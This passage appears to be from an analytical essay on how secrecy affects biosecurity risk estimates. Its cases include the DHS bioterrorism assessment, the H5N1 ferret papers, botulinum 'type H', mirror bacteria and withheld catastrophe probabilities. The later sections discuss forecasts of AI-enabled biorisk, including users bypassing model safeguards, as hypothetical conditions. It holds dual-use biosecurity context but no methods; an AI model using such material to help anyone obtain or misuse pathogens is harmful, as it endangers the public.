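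More seriously, the assessment divided all its results by an undisclosed number so that the risks of the 28 agents added up to 1. Readers could see which agents ranked highest but not how many deaths the model predicted. The committee pointed out that if a new system of alarms and quarantine cut expected deaths from every agent to a third, none of the published figures would change. Even reviewers with access could not reproduce the results, and the division did nothing for security, because the original figures would have been classified anyway. The committee guessed that it was a well-meant attempt to soften the stark numbers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly complained that the department's risk assessments did not show how bioterrorism compared with other threats.

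The committee also found that most of the experts who supplied probabilities came from Battelle. Together, the experts assigned three of the 28 agents about 80 per cent of the probability of being chosen by terrorists, but the executive summary did not disclose this. DHS did not brief the committee on its studies of worst-case scenarios for single agents, though the committee presumed that these had informed the assessment. Parnell and colleagues add that the disease models needed inputs for which no data existed, so the models' detail created an illusion of precision.

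The main dispute was about how to model terrorists' decisions. The model gave each decision a fixed probability, as an engineer might for the failure of a valve. Its estimate of how often terrorists would choose an agent would therefore stay the same even if scientists discovered that the agent was far deadlier than they had thought. The committee wanted models in which attackers observe the defences and pick whatever serves their goals. DHS replied that its intelligence analysts had already allowed for such reasoning, using real but incomplete information about what terrorists do. It added that one committee member had agreed in a meeting that this was possible. It also objected that the proposed models assumed terrorists knew which choices would kill the most people, which the government itself could not always predict. Both sides' arguments had merit, and DHS cited outside specialists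 who thought the question was open.

It is also unclear how much of the committee's change of mind came from reading the assessment. DHS quotes the committee as saying that it received a copy only after issuing the interim report. According to the department's security records, two members, including the chair, got copies on 16 October 2006, months before the report came out. The report's footnotes cite web pages consulted on 1 November, so the committee may have had time to revise it. The committee also worked on the problem for at least another year and might have grown more critical anyway. But it could not have checked the formula or noticed the missing number from a briefing that left them out.

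The committee recommended that DHS report actual risks, ask experts for simpler probabilities, cut unnecessary stages and model terrorists as intelligent opponents. Parnell and colleagues also called for a panel of independent senior reviewers to advise the department's analysts. DHS promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008) to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations. By then it had produced its next assessment. Fox News reported in *Terrorism risk review outdated before release* that the review had taken two years, including six months for DHS to examine the text. Parnell and colleagues thought the new version had the same basic faults.

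### Classified and public forecasters

The bioterrorism model made no predictions that anyone could score. For ordinary political events, though, researchers can compare forecasters who have secret information with those who do not. In 2010 US intelligence officials opened a prediction market on their classified network. Participants used points instead of money to trade contracts that paid out if an event happened, so a price of 60 per cent of the payout implied a probability of 60 per cent. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts.

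Over roughly the same period, the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, ran a public forecasting tournament. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), intelligence officials chose more than 200 questions, about topics such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. The organisers scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

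IARPA's programme manager, Seth Goldstein, and his colleagues compared the two groups on 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, report that the project's best method was 34.7 per cent more accurate than the classified market. The popular claim that the top public forecasters beat intelligence analysts by about 30 per cent is older than this result. David Ignatius made it in The Washington Post on 1 November 2013, when fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a similar figure of 25 to 30 per cent.

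The study does not show that the public forecasters themselves were that much better. The project's best method did not use only its elite "superforecasters". It combined recent forecasts from a wide range of volunteers, gave more weight to those with good records, and pushed the result towards 0 or 100 per cent. The classified forecasts came from a market price, with no such treatment. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) sets out what happened with other ways of combining the public forecasts:

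| Public forecasts | Compared with the classified market |
|---|---|
| Best weighted method | 34.7% more accurate |
| Public prediction market | About equally accurate |
| Simple average | Notably less accurate |

The fairest comparison is between the two markets, which performed almost equally, so most of the gap may come from how the project combined forecasts. The researchers also chose the project's best method after seeing the results, although several others did almost as well. The comparison averaged daily scores, which rewards overstated probabilities on questions that close as soon as the event happens. This may have given the project's survey forecasters an advantage, because they were competing under that rule and the market traders were not.

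Even a draw is surprising when one side can read secret reports. But the analysts chose which questions to answer, and a commenter on the review by technicalities and colleagues pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble for fun. Secret reports may also have contained little about many of the questions. The commenter, who had co-written a white paper on the subject, added that classified markets are hampered by having few traders. The study cannot show whether the secrets had little value or whether relying on a smaller, less varied group of forecasters offset it.

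Another comparison used only forecasts made within the classified world. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and put the same questions to the classified market. The reports used words instead of numbers, so experienced analysts translated them into probabilities. The market was more accurate, which suggests that intelligence agencies can correct some errors just by asking more of their own people. But Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, disputed the result. The accuracy of the analysts' translations closely tracked the accuracy of their own forecasts, so the study may have tested the analysts more than the reports.

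The agencies made little use of the market. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited it, and the market's funding ended in 2020. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why. Sixty per cent mentioned bureaucratic politics and 56 per cent mentioned a lack of interest in numerical probabilities, so secrecy does not seem to have been the main obstacle. But the interviewees generally wanted future platforms to run on unclassified networks, and all favoured including allies to widen the range of views.

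### What biosecurity experts say about secrecy

Eleven biosecurity experts anonymously gave 80,000 Hours their views on secrecy. One said that when they entered the field, they found it hard even to define the problem because nobody would spell it out. This expert thought secrecy led people to overestimate some risks and underestimate others, and blamed a mistaken belief that a few people from similar backgrounds could solve the problem in a closed room.

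Another expert said that a small number of people had gained a great deal of influence by citing information hazards. Where the expert could check these people's reasoning on other subjects, their error rate was "not low enough" to justify that much trust. The expert suspected severe mistakes in the field's picture of the threats but could not identify them without the withheld information, and was usually unimpressed by the secrets that people did share. Junior staff were worse off because they could not work out which tasks mattered most. The expert still kept other people's secrets in order to remain trustworthy.

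One expert who had looked at the risks raised by the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, favoured publicising vulnerabilities because governments rarely fix problems they haven't heard about. The expert also wanted ethicists and policy specialists in the discussion, since scientists alone may misjudge how large or imminent a risk is.

Other experts wanted more restraint. One argued that scientists should stop publishing the genetic sequences of new potential pandemic pathogens because DNA synthesis is now so accessible. Another was irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and write another explaining how to misuse it. A third worried that acknowledging a possible attack could inspire someone, and so would tell only the officials and specialists who need to know. The same expert wanted the field to recruit more experts but never to become a mass movement. A government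 employee proposed safe channels for academics to report dangerous discoveries, since they often have no one to tell.

80,000 Hours chose people it considered trustworthy, so their answers cannot show how common each view is. They are most useful as first-hand accounts of how secrecy affects daily work. Several of those who favour caution also complain about secrecy. One dislikes being unable to discuss important issues, and notes that governments often keep quiet about other countries' weapons programmes for diplomatic reasons unrelated to information hazards.

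### When secret evidence outweighs lost criticism

Insiders have information that outsiders lack, but it has to be good enough to offset the correlation between their errors. Suppose the errors of twenty insiders correlate at 0.5 and those of twenty outsiders at 0.1. If individuals in both groups were equally accurate, the insiders' average would have 3.6 times the error variance of the outsiders' average. For the insiders' average to be better, the secret evidence has to cut each insider's typical error roughly in half. It can easily do so when the answer depends on a hidden fact, such as whether a hostile state has a weapons programme or whether a certain experiment worked. The outsiders' errors will then also be more correlated than 0.1, because they all lack the same fact.

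Secret evidence helps much less with the parts of an estimate that depend on general reasoning. People could see that the formula for repeated attacks was wrong without reading intelligence reports. The National Research Council's committee printed that formula in full and illustrated the ranking of agents with invented data, so the public could check the mathematics without learning which agents ranked highest. DHS could more plausibly claim to know more than outsiders about how terrorists make decisions, but its analysts could have explained their reasoning to reviewers with clearance. Some AI companies now let outside reviewers see withheld evidence on similar terms.

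Outside criticism also has drawbacks. Reviewers with partial access can misunderstand what they see, as DHS said this committee had, and officials who have just learned of an imminent attack cannot wait two years for a review. A closed group can also do well without outsiders if events soon show whether it was right, as they do with forecasts of next month's oil price. Events provide almost no such correction for estimates of catastrophic risk, so a group that makes them in secret suffers most from a lack of critics.

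## Redacted and delayed papers in the life sciences

Most biologists work in open laboratories, so secrecy usually becomes an issue only after someone has done a worrying experiment and wants to publish the results. US officials call such work "dual-use research of concern" if others could directly misapply its results to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. A few people have to estimate how dangerous a paper is to decide how much of it to publish, before most scientists can see the evidence.

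### Who decides what to leave out

An author, funder, editor or peer reviewer may be the first to raise a concern about a paper. In the United States, the government can consult the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of scientists and security experts that can only make recommendations. Accounts of the board's best-known case, two bird flu papers from 2011, differ on who asked for its advice. It was the journals' editors according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, but government officials according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

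Authors can leave out a genetic sequence or part of a method and still publish their conclusion. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) summarise the usual objections in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*: other laboratories cannot repeat a study with missing data, readers cannot see whether the data support the conclusion, and scientists have a strong tradition of openness. The group, which included current and former board members, knew of no life-science paper redacted for security reasons before 2013.

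US policy also made redaction difficult. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* states that since 1985 the policy has allowed only open publication or classification, unless the government invokes export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad. Classification was impractical for the bird flu papers because the scientists had done the work in unclassified laboratories.

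A redacted paper is also of limited use unless vaccine developers and disease surveillance laboratories can get the missing parts some other way. In 2012 they had no channel for this. The board called for one but noted that it raised complex legal questions. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that discussions ended in doubt about whether anyone could build it quickly, if at all. Somebody would have had to decide which scientists qualified, how to preserve the data and when to release it. Casadevall and colleagues were still asking these questions at the end of 2013. Proposals continue, and *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends agreed criteria for redaction and secure platforms with several levels of access.

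### Estimates of the bird flu danger

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed nearly 60 per cent of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 two teams altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin. The danger depended on how easily the altered viruses spread, how often they killed, whether they would behave the same way in people, and whether someone could recreate them from the teams' papers.

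The first public estimates were alarming. Sandman's *Science versus Spin* (2012) traces how Fouchier's claims changed. In September 2011 Fouchier reportedly told a conference in Malta that his virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu, and New Scientist reported that the virus killed ferrets that caught it through the air. In November he called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". His institution announced on its website that bird flu "spreads more easily among humans than previously thought", although nobody had tested that. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, couldn't think of a scarier pathogen, according to a sceptical post on the blog virology.ws.

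In December the board unanimously recommended that both journals publish the findings without the details that would let someone recreate the viruses. It wanted the world to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, which had been uncertain until then. In Bostrom's terms, the board accepted the idea hazard to give a warning and tried to contain the data hazard. The researchers and journals agreed.

Most of the people who then argued about the papers had not read them. *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (Cohen, 2012) says the debate took place largely in "an information vacuum". ABC News reported that all 40 ferrets exposed to Fouchier's virus had died. In January Kawaoka wrote that his virus had killed no ferrets, but Fouchier did not correct the reports about his.

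On 29 February 2012, at a public meeting in Washington, Fouchier gave a much milder account. He said his virus had spread to three of four ferrets in neighbouring cages, and then to two of two in a further test, but that it spread less well than seasonal flu. None of the seven animals that caught it through the air became severely ill. Ferrets had died only when researchers put very high doses directly into their lungs.

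None of the seven ferrets infected with the airborne virus died. This ruled out the most alarming accounts, but the sample was too small to show much else. If the virus killed 35 per cent of ferrets, the chance of seeing no deaths among seven would still be about 5 per cent. If it killed 10 per cent, the chance would be nearly half. Nobody knew how well either death rate would apply to people.

Fouchier maintained that his original manuscript had made clear that ferrets infected through the air did not die. Michael Imperiale, a board member who had read it, told reporters, "We were led to believe by the paper that aerosol transmission is also lethal." Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded both experiments, described the change as mostly a clearer understanding of old data. Outsiders could not compare the two versions, so they could not tell whether the original was unclear or the board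 had misread it. Sandman suspects that Fouchier exaggerated the danger to attract interest and then played it down to get the paper published. He admits he is inferring the motive, and no recording of the Malta talk exists.

Secrecy was only one source of distortion. Sandman noticed that scientists' views on technical questions, such as how well ferrets predict human flu and how many mild human cases doctors had missed, tended to match their views on publication. Anyone could study those questions without seeing the papers. Sandman relied on his own reading of the debate rather than a survey, but his observation suggests that releasing the manuscripts would not have ended the disagreement.

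### Why the board reversed itself

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side.

The members had all read the same manuscript of Fouchier's paper, but they disagreed about its risks and benefits. The majority thought the paper would not help anyone cause harm soon, because his mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought it would, because the altered virus appeared to be as harmful as the original strain. Most members also expected the mutations to help surveillance teams recognise dangerous strains in nature, but the minority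 thought that natural strains might evolve differently and that existing surveillance was too slow to catch one before it spread.

New information may explain part of the reversal. The board heard unpublished data about how the virus was evolving in nature and received a classified security briefing. But the ferret results alone do not seem to have been enough. Cohen reports that seven of the 23 members, contacted after Fouchier's public talk, said that at first glance it had not changed their views. One of them, Arturo Casadevall, was mainly worried that the virus could now spread between mammals at all.

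The options had also changed. According to Casadevall and colleagues, officials had told the board that redaction was not feasible, partly because of export controls, and that the journals would have to publish all of the methods and results or none. A member who preferred redaction to full publication, and full publication to suppression, would have voted for redaction in December and full publication in March without changing their estimate of the danger. The majority also worried that other countries would accuse the United States of withholding information that could protect them, and would cooperate less on flu.

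Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, accused officials of designing the meeting to produce the result. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reports on his leaked letter. Osterholm directs CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research centre with its own news service. He complained that the experts who told the board how easily others could copy the work did similar research and had a stake in the outcome. He also called the classified briefing one of the most useless he had ever heard. Amy Patterson of the National Institutes of Health replied that other members had found the briefing "thorough and helpful", and that Osterholm had raised no objection when he received the draft agenda. Because the briefing was classified, outsiders cannot judge who was right about it.

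Kathleen Vogel, a Cornell researcher who studied the dispute, wrote for PRI that key intelligence analysts had no access to the manuscripts or the board's discussions, and that their agencies became involved only after the first recommendation. The people who knew most about potential attackers therefore could not at first compare that knowledge with the experiments. Susan Ehrlich, another board member who voted against Fouchier's paper, opens her retrospective in *H5N1* (Ehrlich 2014) with the parable of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant and argue about what it is.

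The different votes on the two papers show that members' estimates of danger affected their decisions. Kawaoka had used less virulent strains, and even Osterholm voted to publish his work. But the strains were the same in December, when the board wanted both papers redacted. Losing the option to redact therefore probably explains more of the reversal than the new ferret data does, although the unpublished evidence may have persuaded some members.

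Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June 2012, but the public still lacked a result that Fouchier had described at the March meeting and left out of his manuscript. The majority's reassurance applied only to what the manuscript contained.

### Botulinum "type H"

In 2013, Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported finding a new botulinum toxin in a sample from a baby with botulism. The team called it "type H", the first new type in more than 40 years, and reported that existing antitoxins did not work against it. Because of this claim, the team asked to withhold the toxin's sequence. Other laboratories could have tested the claim if they had the sequence or the bacterium, but the team kept both.

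The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the bacterium in 2011. Officials from several agencies asked again at a meeting with Arnon in May 2012, because they wanted to know whether the antitoxin in the national stockpile would work. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reports that the CDC received it in January 2014, three months after the papers came out. Arnon worried that hackers would steal the sequence, or that someone would demand it under California's public records law.

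An editorial in the journal stated that a government committee had reviewed the botulinum toxin manuscripts and approved their submission. *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (Korch, 2014) corrected this on behalf of the US health department. Officials had not read the manuscripts, had no power to approve them, and had not recommended withholding the sequence. A reader who trusted the editorial would have thought the warning had been independently checked, and so would have given it too high a likelihood ratio.

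Well-qualified outsiders accepted the alarming claim. In December 2013 Casadevall and colleagues, including Keim, Osterholm and Relman, said the toxin had no available countermeasures and praised the redaction as responsible, though they asked how other scientists would confirm the work. Specialists in botulinum toxin were more doubtful. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin argued that the experiments did not establish a new type, and Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School suggested that the toxin might be a hybrid of known ones. Rummel told NPR that when he asked for the sequence, Arnon advised him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin.

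Rummel's suggestion turned out to be right. Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reports that the toxin combined parts of types A and F, and that the stockpiled antitoxin protected mice. Tests on nerve cells gave the same result. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, told CIDRAP in 2015 that the California team had used an older military antitoxin, which she guessed might have lost potency. If she was right, a second laboratory testing a different batch could have revealed the problem before publication.

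The original alarm had some basis, however. In *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019), including Arnon, agree that existing antitoxin neutralises the toxin, contrary to the early claim that nothing worked. But they report that this takes about 500 times as much antitoxin as neutralising the standard type A toxin, so one vial might be too little for some patients. The later reassurance that existing antitoxin would work "just fine" was therefore too simple.

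The public waited fourteen months for the first correction. Anyone who relied on the papers during that time would have overestimated the threat and might have funded an antitoxin that the country did not need. The missing details also affected estimates of how common the toxin was. Rummel pointed out that hospital laboratories could not recognise the toxin without at least part of its sequence, and Fouchier made a similar objection in Scientific American. The absence of further reported cases was therefore weak evidence that the toxin was rare.

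A peer reviewer had urged the authors to wait a year or two for a countermeasure and then publish everything. The reviewer agreed that the risk of misuse was too great to release the sequence immediately, but saw little value in publishing the paper without it. Waiting would have avoided the misleading public claim, but it would also have kept doctors from learning about the toxin, and it would not have helped to test the antitoxin unless the team shared the bacterium.

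Keim later defended the redaction because it warned people of a danger without helping anyone exploit it. But he thought the team should have sent the bacterium to other laboratories sooner, perhaps before publication, and shared the sequence under confidential agreements. US rules already allowed approved laboratories to receive dangerous organisms, and the CDC eventually tested this one without making it public. Lewis and colleagues also favour at least limited disclosure here, because they think the worst plausible outcome is a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe. The department told its critics that it rarely made such discoveries and had seen no immediate threat, so it had chosen to proceed carefully.

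### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (Adamala et al., 2024), an article in Science by 38 scientists, argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist. The group published its reasons at length. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but all known organisms build their proteins from only one form, and likewise their DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The group feared that immune systems would fail to recognise it and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack it, so it might spread among people, animals and plants.

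A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article. It discussed separately whether such a cell could be made and what it might do to different hosts and ecosystems. An immunologist could therefore dispute the claims about infection without being an expert on synthetic cells. Outside specialists had no way to test the earlier conclusion about type H.

The authors, who again included Relman, wrote that they had initially doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks. Several had hoped to create mirror cells, and Kate Adamala, the first author, gave up her own work towards one. Their change of mind carries some weight because it went against their own interests. It does not show that the published report persuaded sceptics, since these scientists changed their minds while preparing it.

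Other scientists objected. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image proteins, argued in Nature in 2025 that a mirror cell was still a distant prospect and that broad restrictions could block useful research on mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs. Both sides could argue from the same published evidence, and much of their dispute was about how early in the process researchers should stop and how soon a complete cell might become possible.

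Openness was also less risky in this case. The group thought that a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments, so an attacker could do little with the report in the meantime. A skilled attacker might be able to use a toxin's sequence much sooner. The report still created an attention hazard, because it publicized a danger that few potential attackers would have considered, and no one can withdraw the idea if the technology arrives early.

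## Estimates of biological catastrophe whose reasons are withheld

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria published about 300 pages of reasons. Several widely quoted probabilities of a biological catastrophe come with far less support, and some people who believe the higher figures say their full reasons are too dangerous to share. Published estimates of the chance that a pathogen will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin civilisation within about a century differ by a factor of around 300. Secrecy about hazards may explain part of that spread, but people also define the event differently, start from different assumptions and have different interests.

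### What the published numbers measure

To decide whether to restrict risky research, a government has to estimate how likely a biological attack is. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, called this kind of assessment "fraught with uncertainty". They put the question to US experts in a modified Delphi study, in which panellists answer, see how the others answered, and answer again, but opinions still differed widely. Boddie (2015), in *Assessing the Biological Threat*, told members of the Biological Weapons Convention that analysts often rely on expert opinion because past attacks are few and intelligence is limited.

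Surveys also ask about very different events. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a 2005 survey for US senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 per cent. A small chemical attack could count as such an attack. Debates about humanity's long-term future concern something far worse. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (Williams) compares estimates of it from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, the forecasting website Metaculus, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022.

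| Source | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 3.3% | Existential catastrophe by 2120 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2.05% | Human extinction by 2100 |
| XPT biorisk experts | 1.01% | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 |
| Metaculus | 0.17% | Population falls by more than 95% by 2100 |
| XPT superforecasters | 0.012% | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 |

Ord's figure is the highest partly because it covers twenty more years and because an "existential catastrophe" includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, as well as extinction. But definitions cannot explain why the two tournament groups' estimates differed by a factor of more than 80, since both groups answered the same question.

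Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2023), reports that many of its leading members put the risk of existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at between 1.0 and 3.3 per cent. Some people close to the movement give lower figures. A reader's reply to *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a forum post about secrecy in the field, quotes 80,000 Hours as putting the risk at around 0.1 per cent and adding, "we haven't thought about this in detail".

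### A tournament question without a debate

The XPT had 169 participants: 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Fourteen of the experts specialised in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students. The organisers recruited partly from people who study existential risk, so Williams warns against treating the group as typical of the field.

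On most questions, participants exchanged written reasons and tried to change each other's minds. The organisers left the questions about biological catastrophe and extinction out of this debate because they feared that written reasons could create information hazards. Participants answered those questions only in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons. The surveys defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to fewer than 5,000 people. The final medians were as follows:

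| Event | Debated? | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity in five years | Yes | 4% | 10.25% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | No | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | No | 0.01% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | No | 1% | 0.85% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | No | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

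For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters and biorisk experts differed by a factor of about 2.6 on the question they debated and by a factor of 100 on extinction, which they didn't debate. Debate might not have narrowed the gap on extinction, though. People tend to disagree more about less likely events, and the groups were closer on natural catastrophe, which they didn't debate either. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters cut their estimate of extinction from engineered pathogens by an order of magnitude, while the experts raised theirs slightly. Only seven of the fourteen experts completed the second survey, so their median may have moved because of who dropped out.

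The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for states and for non-state groups. The superforecasters' medians were 0.15 for states and 0.038 for non-state groups. Yet the experts gave extinction from an engineered pathogen a 1 per cent chance. Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with particular routes to disaster, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as a release by an AI system. Some may have given the most likely number of attacks, which is zero even for someone who thinks one attack is quite possible. Written reasons might have shown which explanation was right.

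### Thorstad's request for the threat model

Thorstad reports that he asked senior effective altruists, including some who worked in biosecurity, for the case behind the high estimates, and that they said they could not give him details because the details were an information hazard. He then proposed that an outside body, such as a major public health agency or the CIA, assess the threat instead, and he says they refused that too. One of them told him that they understood why he could not believe them without a detailed argument and could live with that. He does not name these people, so readers have only his side of the conversation.

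Thorstad instead examines the public arguments, including Ord's case for a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics within about a hundred years. Ord describes accidents at high-security laboratories, the Soviet weapons programme, the growing number of people who can use biotechnology, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to weaponise anthrax. Thorstad accepts most of these facts but argues that they do not justify an estimate of 1 in 30. A laboratory leak as bad as the 1918 flu would be terrible but would not end civilisation, and a thousand-page report for the US government on risky virus research modelled no outbreak with more than 80 million deaths. The Soviet programme employed 9,000 scientists at its height, but an expert on biological weapons concluded that it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Thorstad also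 objects that Ord asks what will happen when groups like Aum Shinrikyo can create a pandemic, but gives no argument for an answer.

One reader objected that Ord's forecast covers many decades of scientific progress, and that nobody can have empirical evidence of what amateur biologists will be able to do in 2085. Another disputed Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical, because he based it on a handful of publications, some by connected groups. Boddie and colleagues' panel was also divided, which makes a consensus look doubtful, although they asked it about attacks in general and not about extinction.

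Bakerlee and Alexanian defend withholding with a hypothetical calculation. They suppose that an unpublished weapon design "represents 5% of catastrophic biorisk" over the next 30 years, and that it will become widely known in ten years anyway. Publicising it today would lengthen the exposure from 20 years to 30, which they say could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. That is right only if the design has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. If it accounts for 5 per cent of the total risk, as their wording suggests, the total rises by only a fortieth, for example from 3 per cent to about 3.08. The calculation still supports caution, but much less strongly, and readers can correct it because all its steps are public.

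They also reply that people seldom need the hidden details. Both say they worked out their priorities mostly from past weapons programmes and published virus research, and they would bet that the mechanics of a speculative threat rarely decide what someone should work on. This supports concern about biological risk, but does little to support a particular estimate of it. Defenders of a 3 per cent estimate can answer Thorstad in public if public facts are enough to justify it. But if those facts justify only 0.1 per cent and secret facts account for the rest, an outsider has to take most of the estimate on trust.

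Refusing a government review is harder to defend, because the reviewers need not publish anything. But Bakerlee and Alexanian worry that news of a possible weapon could prompt a state or a biodefence programme to create it. They also note that vetted insiders sometimes betray their employers, as the CIA officer Aldrich Ames did. An agency might also judge poorly. International Security's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* describes the relationships between US intelligence analysts and scientific advisers as limited and ad hoc. Still, anyone who rejects every possible reviewer for these reasons cannot expect outsiders to accept a high estimate.

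### Who bears the burden of proof

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on Ord, because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The less probable a claim seems at the start, the more evidence it needs. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts with a probability of one in ten million needs a likelihood ratio of about 100,000 to reach 1 per cent, while someone who starts at one in a thousand needs a ratio of about 10. An unexplained warning with a ratio of 4.5, like the one from the hypothetical panel described earlier, would raise the first person's probability to less than one in two million and the second person's to 0.45 per cent.

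Thorstad is closer to the first person. He argues that most events have an astronomically small chance of ending humanity, and that forecasters should start from there. The history of pandemics and weapons programmes is good reason for a low starting estimate, but it is a weaker guide to the second half of this century, when biotechnology may be very different. Ord's defenders expect the technology to improve, but they cannot infer from this how often someone will use it to attempt mass murder, or how often such an attempt will succeed.

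An outsider can infer little from the refusal, since people who believed they had dangerous evidence would withhold it whether or not it was sound. Thorstad can reasonably decline to believe the figure of 1 in 30, but the refusal does not prove that the threat is small.

How much evidence someone must give for an estimate also depends on what they want others to do. A commenter on *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* argues that the risk of natural pandemics justifies most policies for responding to biological catastrophes, and the risk of accidents justifies many of the policies for preventing them. Someone can therefore argue for better masks without proving anything about secret weapons, but a policy that makes sense only if engineered pandemics are very likely requires support for that claim, at least to a reviewer whom the other side trusts.

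### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Forecasts for the next few years are easier to check. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that likelihood would change if AI models reached various levels of ability. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3 per cent a year.

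One of the hypothetical abilities was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert raised the annual risk to 1.5 per cent if AI could do this. The median respondent did not expect it to happen until after 2030, but when the researchers had virologists sit the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk five times their baseline. They might not have accepted that conclusion, because a result that arrives years early may also suggest that the test is easier, or less relevant to real attacks, than they had assumed.

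The experts also expected precautions to lower the risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median estimate rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

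A later study found an error in the opposite direction. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models from mid-2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three main tasks. The median forecasts were 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two groups.

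Virologists overestimated the novices most, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 per cent, and superforecasters came closest, with 8 and 16. The groups were too small to show that one forecasts better than another. But specialists underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it at the laboratory bench, even though nobody was withholding the answers from them.

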